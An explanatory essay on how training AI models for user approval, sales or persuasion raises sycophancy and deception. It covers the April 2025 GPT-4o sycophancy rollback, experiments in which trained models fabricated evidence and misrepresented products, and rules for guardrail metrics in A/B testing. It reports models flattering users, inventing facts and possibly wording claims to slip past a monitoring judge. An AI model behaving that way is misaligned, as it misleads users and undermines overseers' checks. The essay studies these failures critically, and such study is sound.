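Here *d* is the difference in average reward, 0.05, and *β* is the strength of the penalty. With *β* at 0.05, flattery rises from 20% of replies to 40%. With a weaker penalty of 0.02, it rises to 75%, yet the approval rate rises only from 71% to 74%. Strong training can therefore make a model flatter users in most replies even when they only slightly prefer flattery.

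Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses an idealised case of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which real training only approximates because developers have limited data and computing power. It traces sycophancy to the preferences people express rather than to errors in learning them. If that is right, measuring approval more precisely won't remove sycophancy.

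### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of each user, and an additional reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

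OpenAI hasn't published the weights, but the shop example shows how this can happen. Suppose an existing signal scores flattering replies 0.05 lower than honest ones. With *β* at 0.02, training on that signal alone would cut flattery from 20% of replies to 2%. If the shop instead gives half the weight to thumbs-up ratings, which score flattering replies 0.05 higher, the two signals cancel out and flattery stays at 20%. That is ten times as much as with the original signal alone, although that signal still scores flattering replies lower.

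*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how the company chose which version to launch. The New York Times investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers built many candidates and A/B tested the few that scored best for intelligence and safety. Four employees said that users preferred the replies of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

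OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to each new model before launch, a step it called a "vibe check". Some of them said HH felt slightly off. The two accounts differ on how specific this warning was. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users, and set up a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss sycophancy.

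The company had to weigh this unease against favourable A/B tests and generally good results from its offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared sets of questions. It launched the update and completed the release on Friday, April 25. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

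That earlier version, known as GG, had a milder form of the same problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that "the last couple of" updates made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding.

### What the A/B test measured and what it lacked

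OpenAI's A/B tests compared ratings, preferences between replies shown side by side, and patterns of use. But OpenAI had already used thumbs-up ratings in training. A model trained to win approval usually does well in tests of approval, so these tests weren't an independent check on whether approval was still a good proxy. Whether people returned daily was a partly separate measure, but people may return to a chatbot because it flatters them.

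The test may well have been right about what it measured. The complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who aren't a random sample, and the average user may have still liked HH. But the test did not adequately measure whether the model agreed with things it should have challenged. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but its pre-launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Its rival Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

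OpenAI first blamed the GPT‑4o update's flattery on too much focus on short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A longer test would have helped only if users had tired of the flattery. OpenAI later acknowledged that the update had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, which could put people's mental health at risk.

OpenAI had enough users to detect some fairly rare harms. It later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Detecting a 20% rise in that rate would take about 620,000 users per version, so the whole test would need about one in 400 of ChatGPT's weekly users. Errors in recognising such signs would increase the number needed. A more basic obstacle was that OpenAI wasn't yet searching conversations for psychological distress in April, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

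They found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. HH was live for only a few days, so it probably accounts for few of these cases. Individual reports also can't show how many of the crises would have happened without the chatbot. But these reports describe a kind of harm that a count of thumbs-up ratings would miss.

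### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its pre-launch checks. It also committed to treating problems such as deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when it could measure them only roughly and the A/B tests looked good. This commitment may matter more, because the company had overruled a warning in April. OpenAI also planned to try some models on volunteers first, give more weight to staff testers and announce even small updates.

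GPT-5 scored better than GPT-4o on an offline test of sycophancy. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set* lists scores of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for GPT-5's main version and 4 for the version that reasons before answering (lower is better). Such tests can miss sycophancy that develops over a long conversation. One way to look for it is to use simulated users. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) includes mental health tests in which simulated users try to provoke bad replies.

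OpenAI also said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That is probably a better proxy than an immediate thumbs-up, but it still measures whether people are pleased.

The commercial incentive remained. GPT-5, which OpenAI launched in August 2025, was less validating, and some users found it cold. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

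### How strongly people prefer agreement

OpenAI's explanation relies partly on users rating agreeable replies more highly. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found that people do prefer such replies, but only slightly on average. Because agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophantic, the Meta researchers graded both how agreeable each reply was and whether the user's claim deserved agreement.

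Three collections of human choices between replies differed in how strongly people favoured the more agreeable reply. In the collection with the largest effect, people preferred the more agreeable reply 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The smallest gap was 1.5 points. The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had stated a correct fact.

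There was a worrying exception in Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare replies from different models. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap was 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, a collection designed to capture diverse values across five countries, people slightly preferred the less agreeable reply to such claims. Chatbot Arena is closer to the way people rate ChatGPT, so users' ratings may favour agreement particularly strongly in personal conversations, where bad advice can do a lot of damage. Even a weak average preference can be unsafe to optimise, as the shop's 5-point difference in approval showed.

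Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested 14 models on 3,298 messages designed to invite undeserved agreement. Placing a profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. OpenAI had said that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. The Meta experiment provides some evidence of a broad effect, although its users were synthetic and a written profile isn't the same as ChatGPT's memory.

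Developers can reduce sycophancy by subtracting points for agreement if they can reliably detect it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* treats this as the easy part and examines whether they can do it without losing the other benefits of training on human preferences. A penalty on all agreement would also discourage the shop's assistant from telling customers they are right when they are.

### Selling to simulated customers

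El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to compete for customers, voters and social media users. Their abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The detailed results don't support such a simple pairing, so the two figures are not a direct estimate of the trade-off the shop faces.

They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. In the sales task, the model read a description of an electronics product from Amazon and wrote sales pitches, with instructions to stay true to the description. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini then played 20 customers with different biographies, who compared two pitches, gave their thoughts and chose one. The researchers used two training methods:

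- *Rejection fine-tuning* trained the model to imitate the pitches that most customers chose.
- *Text feedback* did the same, but also trained the model to predict the customers' thoughts.

The other two tasks used candidates' biographies and news articles in the same way. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. A larger model, GPT-4o, checked the results for problems including misrepresentation in sales pitches and disinformation in social media posts.

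| Task and model | Training method | Win rate against untrained model | Messages flagged, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% to 2.41% |
| Sales, Llama | Text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% to 2.60% |
| Sales, Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91% to 1.43% |
| Sales, Qwen | Text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% to 1.27% |
| Social media, Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | 55.4% | 1.66% to 3.97% |
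| Social media, Qwen | Text feedback | 57.5% | 1.66% to 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | 52.8% | 7.78% to 6.64% |
| Social media, Llama | Text feedback | 52.4% | 7.78% to 5.53% |

The 6.3% is an excess win rate. Simulated customers chose the trained model's pitch 56.3% of the time, 6.3 points more than the 50% expected if the pitches were equally good. They had to buy one of the two products, so total sales could not rise. The 14.0% is a relative increase, from 2.28% to 2.60% of messages.

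The 6.3-point gain and the 14.0% rise in misrepresentation also come from different training methods. Rejection fine-tuning produced the gain, with a 5.7% rise in misrepresentation, while text feedback produced the 14.0% rise, with a gain of 5.9 points. For elections, the abstract pairs a 4.9-point gain by Llama with increases in disinformation and populist language by Qwen.

The rise from 2.28% to 2.60% is also tiny, at about three more pitches in 1,024. GPT-4o ran its check three times. In the first run, it flagged 18 of the untrained model's pitches and 28 of the trained model's. In each of the other two runs, it flagged 26 pitches from both models.

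Other results are stronger. Qwen's social media posts with disinformation rose from about 17 to 49 under text feedback. One post changed the reported death toll of a bombing from at least 78 to 80. But this check tested only for figures that weren't in the article, and it found fewer of them in Llama's posts after training. In sales, Qwen's largest rise in misrepresentation came with almost no gain in its win rate, so the extra deception wasn't winning customers.

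El and Zou repeated the experiments with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town or the country. Misrepresentation in sales rose by 18% on average. With Llama and text feedback, it rose from about 25 messages to 37, and every run after training had a higher count than any run before it. This is better evidence than the 14.0% figure in the abstract. Populist language rose again, but disinformation in elections was unchanged on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

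The researchers also checked whether real people would respond like the simulated customers. They showed 38 people pairs of pitches for 49 products, written by Llama before and after text-feedback training. People chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), very close to the simulated result. The reported p-value of 0.00016 overstates the certainty because it was calculated as if all 925 choices were independent, although each person made about 24. The check measured which pitch people found more appealing. It did not involve real purchases or test whether the pitches misled anyone.

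In a separate check, GPT-4o's verdicts matched human ones on 18 of 20 sales pitches. Twenty pitches are too few to establish its accuracy on such a rare problem. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged 1% of honest pitches, those errors would make up about 10 of the roughly 25 it flagged. The study is reasonable evidence that training for sales can increase deception, but the shop can't use it to estimate how much to expect.

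### Training a model to change beliefs

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, found a much larger effect in a setting where fabrications are easier to count. They built a game from trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. One model plays the prosecutor and receives a fixed list of evidence. Another plays the judge and gives a probability of guilt after each of three rounds. Any fact the prosecutor presents that isn't in the case materials counts as a fabrication.

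The reward depended almost entirely on how much the judge's probability of guilt changed. With a sceptical judge who started at 10%, training Qwen3-4B raised the average shift from 49 to 86 percentage points, so the judge ended at about 96%. Fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six, although the prosecutor's prompt included an instruction to be honest. In one theft case from before 1914, the trained model cited surveillance video from a pub, although such video did not yet exist. It also increasingly told the judge what to believe, for instance that the probability of guilt was now over 90%.

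A larger model, Qwen3-8B, rose from a shift of 0.37 to the same 0.86. It also fabricated more than twice as much in two tasks it hadn't been trained on, persuading someone to view a house and giving nutrition advice.

The rules of the game gave the prosecutor an incentive to fabricate evidence. The judge was told that the prosecutor might withhold evidence but that any evidence presented was true, and had no access to the list. An invented confession could therefore be as persuasive as a real one. The prosecutor had a limited supply of real evidence but could invent any amount, and the reward included no penalty for lying. These conditions are close to those under which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell predict severe damage, because the objective omitted honesty and almost nothing limited how far honesty could fall.

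Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 games to find out which tactics went with high rewards, adjusting for the strength of each case and for the model and instructions used. Distorting the evidence, telling the judge what to believe and inventing facts were among the tactics most strongly associated with large shifts. Some legitimate tactics, including logical argument, also did well. The reward didn't distinguish legitimate tactics from illegitimate ones, so training could favour whichever successful tactic was easiest to find. These correlations don't establish how much each tactic contributed.

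Some fabrications may have been mistakes. When the researchers asked the models whether claims the models had invented were true, those that had trained for longer accepted more of them. All the models made more errors when the question came in the middle of a trial than when it came on its own.

### Which remedies helped

Telling the model which tactics were forbidden reduced their use, and training it beforehand on honest arguments helped more, but both effects faded once training for belief change began. Training the model to recognise fabrications made it almost perfect at spotting them, but it used forbidden tactics about as often as before.

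The best trade-off came from combining three measures: a list of permitted and forbidden tactics, honest examples written by OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, and a deduction of 0.3 from the reward for each forbidden tactic. The sceptical judge's probability could rise by at most 0.9, so three forbidden tactics would cancel out the largest possible gain. Use of forbidden tactics fell by 72% for the smaller model and about 60% for the larger one. Belief shift still improved by 31% and 49%, compared with about 75% and 130% under unrestricted training. The deductions worked better against pressure on the judge than against distortions such as fabrication.

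These improvements may be smaller than they appear, because the same model, Qwen3.5-35B, played the judge, decided the deductions and later counted the forbidden tactics. A prosecutor can lower its count by using fewer of these tactics or by wording its claims so that the model fails to detect them.

People reviewed 30 games and agreed with 95% of the model's verdicts, but they saw those verdicts first, which may have influenced them. The games all came from untrained models or models trained with deductions, so the human check didn't cover the models trained only for belief change, which produced the study's most striking counts.

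A judge told to believe all the evidence is also a poor stand-in for a customer who can read reviews. It better represents a customer who trusts the shop and cannot test a jacket before buying it.

A different approach is to reward a model for leaving the listener with accurate beliefs. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) created the house and nutrition tasks that Wei and colleagues borrowed. They found deception in about 26% of the models' turns, even when the instructions didn't call for it. They proposed measuring how far the listener's beliefs end up from the truth, and they trained a model against deception, which gave it a deception rate 77.6% lower than that of other models. The method needs a record of what is true, which is simple to provide for a simulated house with five features. The shop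 might be able to provide one for the facts in its product database.

### Evidence from bargaining and from real listeners

The nearest thing to an independent replication is a study of bargaining, *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026). The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to maximise its profit when haggling with another model over everyday goods. After training, it got better deals, but GPT-5.2 rated it less honest. A model from a different company gave different honesty scores but ranked the experiments in almost the same order. When the researchers trained buyer and seller together, the results favoured the seller, and the two sides gained less in total than untrained models had.

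Dishonesty doesn't always lead to a better deal, though. In the same study, untrained models that knew the other negotiator's limit price tended to mislead that negotiator about their own limit, but usually got the smaller share of the gains.

The largest experiments with human listeners are about politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults took part in experiments with models that tried to change their views. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model to predict which replies would be most persuasive, and used it to pick the best of at least 12 at each turn. For the open models they tested, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Optimising for persuasion reduced accuracy with real listeners too, but by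 far less than in the Old Bailey game.

The false claims don't seem to have persuaded people. A model told to use fabricated information made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The most persuasive conversations contained more factual claims of every kind, and the methods that produced more claims also tended to produce less accurate ones.

Something similar could happen in the shop even if each claim were as likely to be accurate as before. Suppose the old assistant makes two factual claims per chat, each with a 0.5% chance of being false, so about 1% of chats contain a false claim. A new version that makes four claims per chat would raise that to about 2%. If detailed replies sell better, choosing assistants by sales would double the number of misled customers, even if the false claims themselves did nothing to increase sales.

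Updates with no stated aim of persuasion can have larger effects. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. The March 2025 version appears to be GG, which OpenAI restored when it withdrew HH.

There is less evidence from ordinary commercial use. Fang and colleagues found that a shopping platform's chatbot raised sales, but they couldn't read its conversations. OpenAI hasn't released the data from its A/B tests of HH. No company appears to have published an experiment that trained an assistant on sales and then measured both its sales and the accuracy of its claims to customers. A shop could run one by training several versions with different weights on sales, assigning shoppers to them at random and having people check a sample of the claims against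 the product database.

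## How guardrails enter the decision to launch

A company that tracks guardrail metrics needs a rule for what to do when one gets worse. It can combine all its metrics into one score, so that gains in some offset losses in others. It can set a limit for each guardrail and reject any version that exceeds it. Or it can rank its metrics, compare versions on the most important one, and look at the next only to break a tie.

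### Three rules, three different choices

Suppose the shop has three candidate assistants and knows their true effects per 160,000 visitors, compared with the old assistant. Each extra sale brings $20 of profit, and the shop puts the cost of a serious complaint at $500. Its limit is 0.2 extra complaints per 10,000 visitors, or 3.2 per 160,000.

| Assistant | Extra sales | Extra complaints | Composite score | Within the limit? |
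|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushy | 1,000 | 16 | $12,000 | No |
| Moderate | 300 | 3 | $4,500 | Yes |
| Cautious | 100 | 0 | $2,000 | Yes |

The pushy assistant has the best composite score, although it doubles complaints. Only the moderate and cautious assistants pass the limit on complaints, and the shop picks the moderate one because it sells more. If the shop instead puts reducing complaints ahead of sales, it picks the cautious one.

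A strict ranking protects customers most but is the hardest rule to use. The shop would have to give up any number of sales to avoid a single complaint, so an assistant that declined to answer most questions might rank above all three. Noise is a bigger problem, because in a test of the shop's size, two equally honest assistants would get exactly the same number of complaints only about 7% of the time. The rest of the time, chance would decide the launch and the shop would never compare sales. The shop could treat small differences as ties, but it would then have to decide how small, which amounts to setting a limit.

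### The case for a single criterion

A composite score requires a company to state how much weight each metric gets before it sees the results. Without one, two teams can look at the same figures and reach opposite decisions, and neither has to explain how much weight it gave to complaints.

*Scalable Decisions using a Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Approach* (Ng and Imbens, 2026) describes trade-offs between metrics in Amazon's supply chain, where a policy that raises revenue may also require more investment. Staff struggled to decide what to launch, partly because the people responsible for different policies had inconsistent objectives. In the proposed method, staff agree on how much of one metric they would trade for another. Software then combines the estimated effects with evidence from similar past experiments and the costs of launching or rolling back, and recommends the decision with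 the lower expected loss.

A single criterion also leaves less room for picking favourable results. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) simulated tests of features that had no effect on any of three metrics. A team that checked one chosen metric once, at the end, would launch fewer than 5% of these useless features. A team that reported whichever metric looked best would launch 14%, or 37% if it also checked the data up to five times and stopped at the first significant result. The team could keep all three metrics and demand stronger evidence from each, but its chance of detecting a real improvement would fall from 79% to 65% in the simulated case.

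Companies can also test a single criterion against their own past experiments. Researchers at Netflix did this in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, rerunning the decisions from 123 past A/B tests under different rules. In each test, they picked a winner with data from some users and estimated its value with data from the rest, which avoids the winner's curse. A rule based partly on a new proxy would have raised the total gain in Netflix's main business metric by an estimated 33%. The evidence was moderately strong (p-values of 0.07 to 0.09), and Netflix adopted the rule. But the researchers judged each rule only by that business metric, so their comparison would have favoured a rule whose gains came from misleading people.

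### When sales buy off safety

In a simple weighted sum, enough extra sales can offset any amount of harm. If a sale counts as a $20 gain and a complaint as a $500 loss, 25 extra sales cancel out one complaint. An assistant that brought in 10,000 extra sales could cause 400 extra complaints and still break even.

Deducting more for each complaint makes this less likely, but the people who choose the amount may be paid according to sales, and the customers who bear the harm have no say in it. The score can also count the deception as a benefit. If the pushy assistant sells 1,000 more jackets by calling them waterproof, the shop credits it with $20,000 and then deducts something for the few customers who write in. The false claim produced both the sales and the harm, so the shop can't treat the sales as a separate good to weigh against the harm.

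Some composite scores use weights estimated from past tests rather than weights that express values. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, combines a sensitive proxy with the outcome Netflix cares about, its "north star". In the programme Chou studied, these were clicks and plays. About 60% of the tested versions had a statistically significant effect on clicks, but only about 25% had one on plays. Chou used 15 past tests, with 50 new versions between them, to estimate which mixture would lead to the best decisions about plays.

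How much weight to give clicks and plays depends on the size of the test. Below about two million users per version, all the weight goes on clicks. At five million, the median size, 52% goes on clicks and 48% on plays, and at 25 million about 90% goes on plays. At every size, the estimated returns were higher with the blend than with plays alone, and at least as high as with clicks alone.

A team that looks only at the proxy can become more likely to launch a useless change as its tests get larger. Suppose a change raises clicks slightly and does nothing for plays. A small test will probably miss the rise in clicks, but a huge one will detect it, and the team will launch. Chou's simulations show this pattern whenever the proxy and the north star are imperfectly aligned. Shifting weight from clicks to plays as tests get larger reduces the problem.

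This method is a sensible way to predict one outcome, but the shop shouldn't use it to decide how much complaints matter. Other things being equal, it gives less weight to noisier measures. Complaints are so rare that they would have almost no influence in a test of the shop's size, however serious each one was.

### The price inside a hard limit

The shop's limit implies a price per complaint whenever it affects a decision, even though people often defend limits on the ground that some harms shouldn't have a price. By choosing the moderate assistant over the pushy one, the shop gives up $14,000 of profit to avoid 13 complaints, so it values avoiding each at more than about $1,080. It also accepts three more complaints than it would get with the cautious assistant in return for $4,000 more profit, so it values avoiding each at less than about $1,330. A composite score that subtracted $1,200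 per complaint from profit would have led to the same choice.

The implied price of a complaint changes with the options available. Suppose a fourth assistant would bring 2,000 extra sales and four extra complaints. The limit excludes it, so the shop gives up $34,000 to avoid one more complaint than the moderate assistant would cause. A supporter of composite scores can reasonably call this inconsistent.

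Ng and Imbens suggest building a guardrail into the score by giving its metric a very large weight. This works more like a strict ranking than a limit, because it lacks the tolerance that makes a limit usable. If the shop counted each complaint as a $50,000 loss, four extra complaints, even if due to chance, would subtract $200,000 from the score and outweigh any plausible gain in sales.

The better argument for a limit is that nobody knows the right price of a complaint to the nearest $100, and a team under pressure can adjust a price more quietly than it can break a published limit. A limit also caps the damage when the price is badly wrong. The shop can get some of the benefits of both rules by excluding every version that exceeds a limit and using a composite score to choose among the rest. *AutoLR* (2026), a system that automates research on recommendation algorithms, does roughly this.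 It gives each candidate a weighted score but rejects the candidate if any protected metric declines by more than a set maximum.

### Testing whether a version is safe enough

In a real test, the shop doesn't know the true effects. Suppose the old assistant draws 16 serious complaints from its 160,000 visitors and the new one draws 20. A significance test gives a p-value of about 0.5, so the rise could easily be luck. A manager who wants to launch might report that the test found no significant harm.

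A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the new version is worse by at least the non-inferiority margin, the largest worsening the decision-maker will accept. The version passes only if the data are strong enough to reject that assumption. In practice, the shop calculates the highest plausible rise in complaints and checks whether it is below the margin. With a one-sided 95% bound, that is

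(20 − 16)/160,000 + 1.645 × √(20 + 16)/160,000

The upper bound is the observed rise of 0.25 complaints per 10,000 visitors plus about 0.62 to allow for chance. The total is about 0.87 extra complaints per 10,000, far above the shop's margin of 0.2, so the new assistant fails.

Failing the test doesn't prove that the new assistant is harmful. The old assistant drew 16 complaints, so the new one would have passed only with 10 or fewer. An assistant exactly as honest as the old one would pass about 14% of the time. To give a harmless assistant the usual 80% chance of passing, the shop would need about 3.1 million visitors per version. It could instead test for false claims, which are far more common than complaints. If 1% of chats contain a false claim and the margin is 0.2 percentage points, checking about 31,000 chats per version would be enough.

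The shop has to set the margin before it sees the results. Otherwise it could choose a margin of 0.9, which would allow complaints to almost double, and still declare success. It should also compare every version with the original assistant, because five launches that each used the full margin of 0.2 would double complaints.

Spotify advises teams new to guardrails to start with ordinary tests for harm, because inexperienced people tend to set margins that are too tight or too loose. This advice is reasonable for common events such as crashes. But ordinary tests are likely to miss rare harms, so beginners who follow the advice would have little protection against the harms that matter most.

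### Putting a number on the risk

Teams often abandon non-inferiority tests because the tests need so many users, according to *Neutral Is Not Free*, a paper by Meta employees. Many platforms instead let a change through if the confidence interval for its effect on the guardrail metric includes zero. This rewards bad experiments, because a smaller test has a wider interval and is more likely to pass.

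The Meta researchers propose calculating the expected loss, which is the chance that a change is harmful multiplied by the average harm if it is. If *m* is the estimated effect (negative when things get worse) and *s* is its standard error,

expected loss = *s* × φ(*m*/*s*) − *m* × Φ(−*m*/*s*)

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point, and Φ is the share of the area under the curve to the left of that point. The formula assumes that every size of effect was equally plausible before the test.

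For the shop, *m* is −0.25 and *s* is 0.375 complaints per 10,000. The new assistant has about a 75% chance of being worse, and if it is worse, it causes 0.41 extra complaints per 10,000 on average. The expected loss is therefore about 0.31 per 10,000. If the shop had found the same complaint rates with a quarter as many visitors, the chance of harm would fall to 63% because the evidence would be weaker. But the expected loss would rise to 0.44 because a much larger harm would still be possible, so a team can't lower its expected loss by running a test too small to detect a difference.

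A company using the method sets two thresholds. It blocks a change if the expected loss is above the higher one, sends it to human reviewers if the loss is between the two, and launches it otherwise. The higher threshold is the most expected loss the company will accept in exchange for benefits the metric doesn't capture, such as simpler code.

The researchers compared the method with 17 past decisions by an expert committee, which had launched 14 changes and blocked three. A threshold of a 1% expected decline reproduced all 17 decisions. When they left out each case in turn and set the threshold from the others, the method matched all 14 launches and two of the three blocks. The evidence is encouraging but thin, because it includes only three blocked changes and doesn't test whether the committee's decisions were right.

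With several guardrails, a company can apply the threshold to the worst result or to a weighted sum, but a weighted sum again lets a gain in one metric hide a loss in another. *Multi-Metric Adaptive Experimental Design Under a Fixed Budget with Validation* (2025) favours the version whose least promising metric has the best chance of passing. A version with a 44% chance on each of two metrics would therefore beat one with 90% on the first metric and 10% on the second, although the losing version has the higher average.

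### Spotify's rule for many metrics

Most companies track many metrics, and each additional test is another chance to make a mistake. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, set out the rule that Spotify uses to recommend whether to launch a change. The change must meet four conditions:

- At least one success metric is significantly better.
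- Every guardrail metric passes a non-inferiority test.
- No success, guardrail or other monitored metric is significantly worse.
- No check on the quality of the experiment, such as the test for a sample ratio mismatch, finds a problem.

In one example, a team wants people to play more music. The team uses minutes spent on podcasts as a guardrail, in case the extra music merely replaces podcast listening. It also monitors the share of users whose app crashes.

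They prefer this to a single composite criterion because a good composite takes long research and broad agreement, a large company may be too varied for one, and staff may find the result hard to interpret. A composite also tends to leave out the checks for harm to users.

The second and third conditions can conflict. Suppose the margin allows a 1% fall in podcast listening, and a very large test finds a fall of 0.2% with little uncertainty. The change passes the non-inferiority test, but the fall is statistically significant, so the rule recommends against launching. Larger tests can detect smaller falls, so they let a team use less of the margin. In practice, Spotify teams weigh a guardrail failure in their decision instead of treating it as an automatic veto.

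The conditions also need different corrections for chance. If improving any one success metric is enough, a useless change has several opportunities to pass by luck, so a team with five success metrics should divide the usual 5% error rate among them. Guardrails don't need this correction because they all have to pass. A change that worsens one guardrail by the full margin can launch only if the test for that guardrail wrongly passes the change, which happens at most 5% of the time, however many other guardrails there are.

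*Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026) calls the unnecessary correction widespread. It rightly concludes that the correction isn't needed, but argues this on the poor grounds that wrongly passing a guardrail only makes it easier to launch. Guardrails are meant to stop harmful changes from launching too easily. The correction is unnecessary because a change must pass every test, which already limits that risk.

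Guardrails create the opposite problem of blocking good changes. Suppose a change is harmless and each of five independent guardrails has an 80% chance of passing it. The chance that all five pass is

0.8⁵ = 0.33

If each guardrail test has 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of passing a harmless change, the chance that such a change passes ten independent guardrails is 11%. To keep an 80% chance of launching a good change with one success metric and five guardrails, Schultzberg and colleagues would give each test about 97% power, which takes roughly twice as many users. In their simulations of good changes with independent metrics, corrections like this raised the share that met every launch condition from 26% to 86%. The problem is much smaller when guardrails move together. With almost perfectly correlated guardrails, a harmless change passed all five 77% of the time even without the correction.

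Each ordinary test for harm adds to the chance of a false alarm. If a change affects nothing, ten independent tests at the 5% level will produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time, since 1 − 0.95¹⁰ is 0.40. Spotify divides the 5% among all the tests for harm and experiment quality. With 14 such tests, each would have a false-alarm rate of about 0.36%.

This solution makes rare harms harder to detect. With a one-sided test at the 5% level, the shop has about a 75% chance of detecting a doubling of complaints. At the 0.36% level, the chance falls to 35%. The shop should therefore give complaints a margin and a non-inferiority test rather than add them to a long list of metrics to watch. It should also keep the list of guardrails short, because with each minor one it adds, it needs more data to test the important ones properly.

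Published figures on how often guardrails stop launches are easy to misread. Spotify reports that it rolls back 42% of experiments after guardrails detect a decline, but later explains that this figure includes experiments that simply failed to improve their success metric, so it doesn't measure how much harm the guardrails caught.

### Guardrails in experiments run by AI agents

Decision rules matter more when software proposes and tests the changes. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, has built a system in which AI agents suggest changes to its recommendations, write the code, run A/B tests and interpret the results. *AgentX* (2026) reports that in three weeks the system turned 374 ideas into 100 tests and 10 changes good enough to launch. Each of the system's three workers ran about 12 experiments at a time, compared with 1.5 for an engineer working by hand.

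Most of the guardrails in Kuaishou's AgentX system don't work as vetoes, although the company describes the system's judgement as "guardrail-vetoed". AgentX combines several business objectives into a score for lifetime value, the long-term worth of users to the company. A change can pass despite a fall in one guardrail if the overall result is good, but a severe decline blocks it. Moderate declines go to human reviewers, who can approve an exception if the gain is large enough.

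Kuaishou combines the metrics because noise in individual guardrails would otherwise stop too many good changes. Spotify's arithmetic shows that this problem is real. But averaging also hides real declines. If four equally weighted objectives change by +0.3%, +0.2%, +0.1% and −0.4%, the average is a gain of 0.05%. Kuaishou says its design catches harmful changes without suppressing good ones, but it doesn't report how many harmful changes the score missed.

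One AgentX test shows the value of checking more than the average. The change promoted videos that people tended to share, save or replay. Kuaishou's two main measures, per-capita watch time and user watch time, rose by 0.034% and 0.021%, gains too small to be reliable, while use per device among people aged 18 to 30 fell by 0.032%. Several measures of content variety also fell slightly. The agents concluded that the change was promoting some low-quality viral videos and added a quality threshold. The second version raised user watch time by 0.071%.

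This is a good use of disaggregated results, although declines that small could have been noise. Kuaishou says that measures of user experience "remained stable" in the second test but gives no new figure for the 18-to-30 group, so it isn't clear whether the group's decline went away. The guardrails it describes measure activity, retention and revenue, not whether videos mislead or harm people.

Jiang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A/B Agent*, describe another Kuaishou system, which adjusts how the company recommends products. It scores each experiment as

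*U* = Σ *w*ⱼ Δⱼ − *λ* Σ *w*ₖ max(0, −Δₖ)

The first sum adds up the changes in the core metrics, Δⱼ, each multiplied by a weight. The second adds up only the declines in the guardrails, Δₖ, and *λ* sets how heavily they count. This improves on a plain average because a rise in one guardrail can't cancel a fall in another. However, a rise in sales can still cancel a fall in a guardrail. With every weight at 1 and *λ* at 2, for example, a 4.8% increase in sales would outweigh a 2% fall in watch time.

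The system also gives less weight to a measured change when the measurement is less certain. This helps prevent launches based on lucky gains, but it also makes uncertain harms count for less. If the shop gave its four extra complaints a confidence weight of 0.5, they would count as two. Under the expected-loss method, by contrast, more uncertainty makes a change harder to launch.

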